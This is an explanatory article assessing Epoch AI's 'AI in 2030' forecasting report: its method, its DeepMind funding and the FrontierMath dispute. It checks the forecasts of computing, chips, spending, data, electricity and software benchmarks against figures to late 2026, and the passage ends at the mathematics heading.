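# Epoch AI's "AI in 2030" report: its forecasts and the record since September 2025

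## Who wrote the report, who paid for it and how it forecasts

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, published *AI in 2030: Extrapolating current trends* on 16 September 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the 119-page report. In it, Epoch forecasts what AI will be able to do by 2030 if the computing power, money, data and electricity that go into it keep growing as they have in recent years, and what that growth will require. The forecasts of AI's abilities cover software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather forecasting.

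The PDF names no individual author, although its disclaimer refers to "the authors". An online bibliography lists the short web version as Owen (2025), *What will AI look like in 2030?*. David Owen is a senior researcher at Epoch, and the forecasting method builds on Owen's earlier work on how predictable test scores are.

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The success of a 2022 paper on the growth of computing in AI led the group to found an institute. It now keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, builds and runs tests of AI models, and takes paid commissions. The institute reported 21 full-time staff and spending of $5 million in its review of 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). It takes no position on AI policy, or on whether faster progress in AI is good for the world. Its founders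 have differed on that question. Director Jaime Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that one co-founder left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating work.

### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of computing used in this process, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Inference compute is the amount used each time someone runs the finished model. Reasoning models, which became prominent in late 2024, use more inference compute because they work through intermediate steps before answering.

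Developers train large models on clusters, which are large groups of AI chips connected to work on one training run. Since chips differ in speed, Epoch measures total capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

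### From computing power to abilities

"AI in 2030" starts from the claim that computing power drives AI progress. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and this holds loosely even across different designs. Epoch reports that training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions.

Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch extrapolates this trend to 2030, partly because the same method, applied in 2020, would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and fivefold growth by about 3,000. Epoch forecasts training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest cluster of 2020, which could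 perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, would have needed a little over 3,000 years to complete such a run.

Trends can stop, and Epoch looks for whatever might stop this one. Its web summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, goes through six candidates:

- larger models might cease to improve;
- training data might run out;
- electricity might fall short;
- developers might find the expense too great;
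- developers might turn to more efficient algorithms instead;
- developers might move their chips from training to inference.

Epoch accepts that scaling is getting harder because each step needs more money, power and chips, but it finds little sign that larger models have stopped improving. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an early model trained at a larger scale than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher on GPQA than GPT-4o, which is roughly the gain that past scaling would suggest.

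Epoch concludes that no single obstacle clearly prevents growth to 2030. Several moderate obstacles could still combine to prevent it. Epoch names investment as the largest uncertainty. Investment pays for the computing that produces better models, and the prospect of better models is a main reason to expect the investment. This cycle can continue for years, but it can also reverse if the models disappoint.

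The remaining step is to forecast abilities from computing. Epoch holds that once models begin to improve at a task, more scaling predictably improves them further in most cases. One can therefore extrapolate any benchmark on which scores have started to rise, and ask what work a model with the projected score could do. Epoch calls the result a minimal baseline for what AI should be able to do if trends hold. It checks this baseline against how people already use AI and what specialists in each field expect.

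### Why algorithms and data come second

Epoch agrees that better algorithms have driven progress too, but argues that the most important ones were general methods that let developers use more computing power. It takes this view from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. One of Epoch's examples is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch also points to some evidence that researchers need large amounts of computing power to discover new algorithms. It observes that even the Transformer did not change the growth trend in training compute, so another invention within five years probably would not either.

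That last observation supports Epoch's forecast of computing better than its forecast of abilities. A new algorithm could make models much better without changing spending on chips. Epoch calls this a key uncertainty and accepts that abilities could improve faster than it predicts.

Reasoning models are a difficult case for Epoch's forecasting method, because reinforcement learning, a training technique that rewards a model for successful attempts, suddenly made inference compute far more useful. Epoch replies that many researchers had foreseen the need for something like this, that the technique worked only once models were large enough, and that its results also improve with more compute. But Epoch concedes that such breakthroughs are "inherently hard to predict".

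Epoch argues that computing limits general-purpose models more than data does. Public text, images, audio and video could sustain growth for at least a few more years. Developers can also use computing to generate data through reasoning training, in which a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generated trillions of tokens (fragments of words) from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. This works best in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In biology and weather forecasting, getting new data often means running an experiment or installing a sensor, and Epoch treats data as a bottleneck in those fields.

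### How Epoch draws the curves

Epoch describes its forecasting method on one page of an appendix. For each field, it picks benchmarks relevant to real research work and collects scores from public leaderboards and developers' announcements. It keeps only scores that were plausibly the best when they came out, so the curve tracks the highest score to date rather than the average model's score.

Next it rescales each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1:

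rescaled score = (score − chance) / (perfect − chance)

On a test with four options per question, guessing yields 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 45/75, or 0.6. Epoch then fits a sigmoid to the rescaled records. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Its standard form is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches one half, and k sets how steep the climb is. The curve is symmetrical: going from 10% to 50% takes exactly as long as going from 50% to 90%. Once the records have passed the middle, the rest of the path is largely settled. While scores are still low, small differences between models can move the finishing date a long way. Epoch accordingly trusts the method most after a benchmark has reached mid-range scores.

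Epoch draws a 90% prediction interval around each curve, a band that should contain nine out of ten new scores if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that scores scatter around the curve in a bell shape. Epoch calls the bands indicative and says the true uncertainty is larger.

Epoch argues that computing drives progress, yet it fits its curves only to scores and dates, leaving out training compute. The curves carry forward whatever mix of chips, algorithms, data and effort produced the recent pace. If that mix changed, for instance because investment collapsed in 2028, the forecast would not slow. An advantage of leaving out compute is that the curves can be right even if Epoch has overrated its importance relative to algorithms.

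The highest achievable score on a benchmark is also uncertain, because many benchmarks contain faulty questions that put a perfect score out of reach. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, nobody knows the maximum, so Epoch chose a value from the low end of an estimated range. Epoch expects this uncertainty to have little effect on its forecasts, because most scores were still well below the maximum.

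The method's most serious limit is that it cannot project progress in abilities that have not yet begun to improve, because scores at the level of guessing show no trend to extend. It would therefore miss a surprise advance in such abilities. Epoch's example in September 2025 was proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which it thought plausible before 2030 but could not date.

### Who pays Epoch

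According to the report's cover, Google DeepMind commissioned it, and its views "do not necessarily reflect the position or endorsement of Google DeepMind". The fee is not public, but Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Epoch's *Our funding* lists a "Joint report" with DeepMind for 2024/25, without a title or an amount. That entry may refer to this report or to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, another paper that DeepMind commissioned.

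Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose listed grants to Epoch totaled about $21.8 million by the time the report appeared. It granted another $26.1 million in 2026. Listed donations from all donors for 2025 total nearly $10 million, and Epoch raised $10.3 million that year from donors and clients together. Commissions therefore brought in only a small share, unless Epoch spread the grants over several years in its accounts.

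Many of Epoch's clients nonetheless have a stake in its forecasts. Its clients include OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, as well as British and European government bodies. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it would probably gain financially if the growth it forecasts happened. It discloses this and says such gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

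### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch had already faced a controversy over industry money. In late 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and OpenAI soon announced a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025 a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except a set of 50 that Epoch held back.

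Critics objected to the secrecy and the access, a reaction Meyer (2025) covered for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. Epoch replied on LessWrong that it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material, and one commenter urged it to get that in writing. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he added that Epoch could not vouch for the result before running its own test on held-back problems, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

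In June 2025 Sevilla admitted that Epoch had been wrong to disclose OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. Sevilla also acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores, and promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access.

The episode matters for *AI in 2030* because one of the three curves in the mathematics chapter is based on FrontierMath. If a model had learned from the solutions, its score would be too high. Since the method keeps only record scores, a single inflated record could make the forecast date earlier. The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch warns in the report that brute-force calculation might solve some questions with numerical answers, but when discussing the benchmark it doesn't mention OpenAI's payment or OpenAI's ownership of the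 questions.

### How far the funding explains the framing

Little is publicly known about DeepMind's influence. Epoch disclosed that DeepMind paid for a report on this subject. Epoch says that before taking on a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. No public document shows that DeepMind altered a finding. Epoch had also reached a similar view on computing in August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, so the main conclusion is unlikely to have come from the commission. It is harder to tell whether the commission affected the choice of subjects.

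Epoch AI says it concentrated on science because leading AI companies name science as a goal, the field has good benchmarks, and researchers adopt new tools quickly. But it also argues that automating ordinary work across the economy would probably matter more in the short and medium term, since explicit research and development accounts for only about 20% of recent growth in US labour productivity. The focus on science suits DeepMind, which presents itself as a company that advances science. The science chapters also take their organising scheme, five kinds of opportunity, from a 2024 essay by DeepMind staff, including Juan Mateos-Garcia and Pushmeet Kohli.

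Weather forecasting fits the report's core argument least. The leading systems are small and specialised, so a thousandfold increase in the largest training runs has little bearing on them. DeepMind's GenCast, for example, took five days to train on 32 chips. Epoch gives a timeline of milestones for this field instead of a fitted curve. DeepMind, the client, is also a leader in weather forecasting, so a reader can reasonably suspect that its interests helped to set the agenda here.

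Google's work appears throughout the report. In biology the main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. An appendix on how AI might cut greenhouse gas emissions lists seven applications already in use or on trial. Five draw on evidence about Google products or projects, including rerouting aircraft to avoid condensation trails, choosing efficient driving routes and cooling data centres. Some of this prominence is to be expected, since any survey of AI in biology would feature AlphaFold, whose lead developers shared a Nobel Prize. Epoch also reports facts unfavourable to Google, such as a 48% rise in the company's emissions before offsets between 2019 and 2024, much of it because of AI data centres.

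Epoch declines to forecast when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, which it calls general intelligence. Existing benchmarks may miss the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody knows which of its current weaknesses more computing power will fix. Epoch forecasts by extending existing trends, so its method cannot give a date for general intelligence, which has no trend to extend.

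Epoch's method does not explain why the report covers risk so briefly. "We have not examined the risks that come with transformative technology," Epoch writes in its conclusion, before giving one paragraph to cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous agents, job losses and political tension. AI's possible climate benefits get an appendix of about five pages. Epoch's neutrality on policy explains why it recommends no regulation, but it could have forecast dangerous abilities without recommending any policy. It also had relevant material. The software chapter cites Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges on which models were steadily improving, and the biology chapter extends a curve for questions about laboratory protocols. DeepMind, the client, seems to have had no general objection to the subject, since Rohin Shah, a research scientist there, told Epoch AI that the company was working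 to extend the Rosetta Stone method to forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

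## Forecasts of computing, money, data and electricity, and the record so far

Epoch derives AI's future abilities from growth in its inputs, so most of the report's first half concerns computing, money, data and electricity. By December 2026 there were about fifteen months of new evidence on each, enough to test some of the forecasts. However, AI companies mostly don't disclose the most important number, training compute.

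### The largest training run

Epoch AI forecasts a run of 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030, which would take about 3,200 years on a 2020 cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It would take longer in practice, since no cluster sustains its peak speed.

Epoch describes this 10²⁹ FLOP run as 1,000 times the size of the leading runs of 2025, which does not fit its own data. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), opened the day after the report came out. It cites Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest model at that time. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times that. The figure of 1,000 is correct if "leading models" means those trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that several had probably passed by then.

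The choice of baseline affects how demanding the forecast is. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP between late 2028 and mid-2029. Growth of about 2.7 times a year would be enough to reach that level by the end of 2030, so the forecast could come true even if the trend slowed sharply.

The baseline also affects how much of the world's hardware one model would need. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 occupied about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, and it expects that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. A run 200 times larger and of the same length would occupy about 8% of the 2030 total. A run 1,000 times larger would occupy about 39%, which is more than any single company seems likely to reserve for one model.

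In an undated summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Because developers seldom publish their training compute, the lack of a larger known run does not show that growth stopped in 2025. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urged developers to publish the numbers, since they already know them.

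Data centres are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. The record stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. One of the record holders, the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, has since grown to about 700,000, according to Epoch AI.

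Such a site could complete roughly 2.4 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in two months, assuming 700,000 H100s that can each perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at a third of that speed. Growth of four to five times a year from Grok 4 would imply a run of roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. So the hardware for a run close to the trend exists, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is larger than New Carlisle. It is unknown whether anyone has devoted a whole site to one model for that long.

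The largest sites are growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, more slowly than training compute, which is growing four- to fivefold. Longer training runs used to make up some of the difference, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to them. But very long runs are a poor investment, because a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Reports available in 2025 suggested that leading runs had settled at around two months. Epoch warns that growth in training compute could therefore slow after 2027, unless developers add chips faster or spread each run across several sites.

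### Installed chips

The forecast for the world's total stock of AI chips is easier to check. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow 2.3 times a year and reach 600 million H100-equivalents by 2030. The report's figure for mid-2024 is 3.7 million, and the quarterly estimates in Epoch's later chip database add up to a similar total. At the forecast growth rate, the stock would reach about 13 million at the end of 2025 and 600 million around the middle of 2030.

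The actual stock grew faster than forecast. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were already running. The stock had tripled in a year. The estimates draw on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the figure for a given chip could often be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, so the lead over the forecast may be smaller than these estimates suggest.

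Growth has since moved closer to the forecast rate. In October 2026 Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. In November Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in the past year.

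Li's headline number is higher because it measures capacity for running AI agents. An H100-equivalent reflects a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but a chip running an agent often waits for data from memory or from other chips. Newer hardware delivers data from both sources much faster, so capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as fast as the number of H100-equivalents.

Epoch used its forecast to answer the objection that there would be too few chips for everyone to use AI. It assumed three billion workers, each working a third of the time, with a quarter of their tasks suitable for remote work. Giving one H100-equivalent to each worker doing such a task at any moment would take 250 million, less than half the projected stock. That calculation is for 2030, and supply was tight well before then. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an analysis in which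 demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### What clusters cost

The report puts the price of a cluster for a 10²⁹ FLOP training run at $200 billion, while the web summary gives "over $100B". Both figures are for buying the cluster. Developers use the same hardware for years and for many purposes, so Epoch AI expects any one model's share of the cost to be only billions of dollars. The hardware price of leading clusters had been growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the cost of training a leading model by a factor of about 2.5.

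Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. If the cost of a similar site grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, it would pass $100 billion in under two years and $200 billion in under three, which fits the forecast.

However, Epoch's lower price for the cluster, $100 billion, looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt. *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw about 10 gigawatts, and a data centre of that size would cost $380 billion at that price. Some of the gap may come from buildings and power equipment that the $100 billion figure leaves out. Still, building a cluster of that size for $100 billion would require the cost per gigawatt to fall by almost three-quarters.

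### Spending and revenue

The largest cloud companies pay for much of this construction. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In April 2026, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the big cloud firms' expected spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026). That is 1.8 times the 2025 total, though not all of it goes to AI.

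Developers' own spending on computing has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending has been tripling annually. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

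Epoch AI argued that revenue could justify such spending. The leading developers' revenue had been growing by a factor of two to three each year, and Epoch projected that it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch usually measures revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Just before the report came out, Epoch AI (2025) put OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion and Anthropic's at $5 billion. In October 2026, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. The two companies' total had grown almost sixfold in about fourteen months, from $18 billion to $105 billion. Tripling each year would have brought it to about $65 billion.

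Most of that lead over the trend came from Anthropic. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter. Actual sales give these run rates some support. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported quarterly revenue equivalent to about $46 billion a year. OpenAI roughly tripled its run rate over the year to August 2026, as Epoch's trend would predict.

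Adding the two companies' revenues overstates the total somewhat, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners and OpenAI does not, as Axios (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI's growth may also have stalled. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The forecast could still come true if growth slowed considerably, because growth of about 40% a year from $105 billion in October 2026 would bring the two companies to $300 billion by the end of 2029.

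### Investors

It is less certain that investors will wait for that revenue, and Epoch named a shift in investor sentiment as one of the most credible ways its forecast could fail. The cloud companies long paid for data centres with cash from their businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

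AI shares fell sharply soon afterwards. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

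The fall in share prices weakens one of Epoch AI's arguments. Epoch AI had cited chipmakers' high valuations as a sign that markets expected AI to generate over a trillion dollars a year, and lower valuations imply lower expectations. It is too early to see an effect on construction, because companies order chips and power years ahead. Epoch AI thought that existing plans supported growth until 2028. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic by Campbell Hutcheson, listed in Epoch AI's overview of AI finances, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the next thing to hold back computing, but it was written before the sell-off. The companies' spending plans for 2027 will be a better test than their share prices.

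### Data

Training datasets for language models had been growing 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public text written by people is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, and expects developers to use it up before 2030 if they continue at that rate. It writes in one passage of the report that the text could run out before 2027, but says in the web summary that there is enough to last until at least 2027. Developers can use it up sooner by "overtraining", or training a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, to make the finished model cheaper to run.

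Epoch's first answer to the shortage is to train on images, audio and video, which might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more. With data use growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, a tenfold increase alone would sustain growth for a little over two years, from 2027 to about 2029. The added data would also have to make models better at valuable work, and in 2025 models were still weaker with images than with text.

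The other answer is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day for users, or some 36 trillion a year, about a third of the low estimate for all public text. Models can therefore generate enough text, but their output reflects what they have already learned, and Epoch AI acknowledges early evidence that training on it may fail to add certain new abilities. Epoch expects hard problems with checkable solutions to become especially valuable as a source of synthetic data.

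Public evidence from 2026 does not settle whether human text has run out, because leading developers rarely reveal what they train on. Stewart reported that Epoch's index of AI abilities was still rising at its usual pace in October 2026, which counts against a data shortage severe enough to halt progress. The index does not show whether synthetic data has replaced human text or developers still have some human text left.

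### Electricity for the largest run

The power drawn by leading training runs had grown by a factor of 2.1 each year, and Epoch AI extended this trend to forecast about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce. Epoch gave the starting point as "over 100 MW". Starting from exactly 100 megawatts, that growth would reach only about 4 gigawatts in five years, so the forecast implies a starting point of nearly 250 megawatts. Epoch was more confident that the largest runs would reach at least several gigawatts. It thought developers could get enough power by using solar panels with batteries, building gas plants that do not depend on the grid, or dividing a run among several locations.

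So far the largest sites are keeping pace. The record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle draws 1.1 gigawatts, and growth from that level at the same rate would reach 10 gigawatts in under three years.

### AI's share of the world's electricity

Epoch AI also forecasts AI's total electricity use, but its figures conflict. The report's key findings put AI at 1.2% of world demand in 2030. Epoch says elsewhere in the introduction that AI data centres could easily reach "2+%", and a box of worked calculations gives 2.4%.

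The box starts from 10 TWh (terawatt-hours, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2023 and doubles the figure every year. Seven doublings would give 1,280 TWh in 2030, but the box gives 640 TWh, which is one doubling short. Its emissions estimate is 124 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, about the average for the world's grids. At that rate, 640 TWh would produce 256 million tonnes. The stated emissions correspond to 310 TWh, which is also 1.2% of the 26,300 TWh that Epoch expects the world to use.

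The key findings contain a likely explanation. They have AI's electricity use growing 1.6 times a year rather than doubling, and seven years of such growth turns 10 TWh into about 270. A rate of 1.63 gives 310. Epoch probably calculated its headline figures with the slower rate and then described a faster one in the box. The choice makes a large difference:

| Basis for 2030 | Electricity | Share of world demand | CO₂ at 400 g/kWh | Share of world emissions |
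|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1.6 times a year | about 270 TWh | 1.0% | 107 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| Implied by the stated emissions | 310 TWh | 1.2% | 124 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| Stated in the box | 640 TWh | 2.4% | 256 million tonnes | 0.7% |
| Yearly doubling, done correctly | 1,280 TWh | 4.9% | 512 million tonnes | 1.3% |

Epoch's emissions range of 0.03% to 0.3% of the world total therefore depends on the slower growth. The low end assumes all the power is as clean as solar, which Epoch considers unlikely. The range also leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

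The starting figure also seems low. As a check, Epoch multiplied 3.7 million H100-equivalents by 700 watts each and got about 23 TWh a year for mid-2024. This covers only the chips. A whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch's later database.

Later estimates also suggest that AI is using more electricity than forecast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. At that power, they would use almost 90 TWh in a year, more than twice the 41 TWh that growth of 1.6 times a year from 10 TWh gives for 2026. Chips do not always run at full power, but that can hardly account for a twofold gap. By July, Epoch AI estimated that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State.

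The International Energy Agency also expects more growth than Epoch's headline forecast. All data centres together used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 TWh for 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). AI's share of that 515 TWh increase is about 386 TWh, or 1.5% of world demand, not counting what AI already used in 2025. At the grid's average carbon intensity, AI's share of the increase alone would produce about 0.4% of world emissions, above the top of Epoch's range. The agency also sees slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on growth.

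### Forecasts and latest figures

| Input | Epoch's forecast | Latest figure | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, largest known) | Cannot be judged yet |
| Installed AI chips | Growth of 2.3 times a year, to 600 million H100-equivalents by 2030 | About 20 million sold by the end of 2025; capacity up 2.6 times in the latest year | Above trend |
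| Cost of the largest cluster | $100 billion to $200 billion by 2030 | About $35 billion (New Carlisle) | On trend |
| Developers' revenue | Growth of about 3 times a year, to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 | $105 billion run rate for OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 | Above trend, though OpenAI may have stalled |
| Training data | Public text may run out from about 2027; other data fills the gap | No direct public measure | Cannot be judged yet |
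| Power for the largest run | About 10 GW by 2030 | 1.1 GW at New Carlisle; the record for one site doubles every 10 months | On trend |
| AI's share of world electricity | 1.2% in 2030 | At least 1.5% in 2030, from the International Energy Agency's projection | Above trend |

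## Forecasts of what AI can do, and the record so far

Epoch AI's argument holds only if more computing produces more capable models. Epoch gave dates for its forecasts in software and mathematics, looser ranges for molecular biology, and no measurable target for weather forecasting. By December 2026, models had beaten the mathematics forecasts and arguably met the first software forecast on time. Most of the other forecasts were not yet due.

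### Software

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real programs. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the grading tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. A solution counts only if it passes them all.

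In September 2025, Epoch put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at around 70% and forecast that models would solve the benchmark in 2026, without saying what score counts as solved. At first the record rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). If scores had continued along an S-curve at that pace, they would have reached 94% around the end of 2027.

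Models got there in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* called this a "huge discontinuous jump" from the 80.8% of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Codesota's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 93.9% as the highest of 81 recorded scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. That would put the highest achievable score at 90–95%, so by this measure models solved the benchmark on schedule.

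OpenAI's audit casts doubt on what the score measures. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests require a particular function name that the problem description doesn't mention, and others check for features it doesn't specify.

If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 84%. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. A model could pass a flawed problem by guessing the missing requirement, or because its training data included the answer. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

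Anthropic filtered out answers that looked memorised, and its model's results held up however strict the filter, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the model's system card. Memorisation may still have inflated the score, but it probably does not explain the whole jump.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and a second score on any cleaner set of problems.

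Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one programmers apply to each other's work. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four of them review 296 AI-written fixes, along with human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for that strictness, METR concluded in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the fault.

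The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may have fallen since. A small test from September 2026 still points to a large gap. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) set models ten tasks from companies' private code, which they could not have seen in training. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of them. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and they may be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified.

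RE-Bench consists of longer tasks in AI research engineering, similar to take-home assignments for job candidates. Each takes a person about eight hours. Epoch AI saw slower progress on this benchmark and forecast that AI would solve it in 2027, so the forecast is not yet due.

Both benchmarks use well-defined tasks. Epoch found no benchmark that thoroughly covers open-ended work, such as building a new database from a list of broad requirements, and did not forecast when AI will be able to do such work.

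### Mathematics

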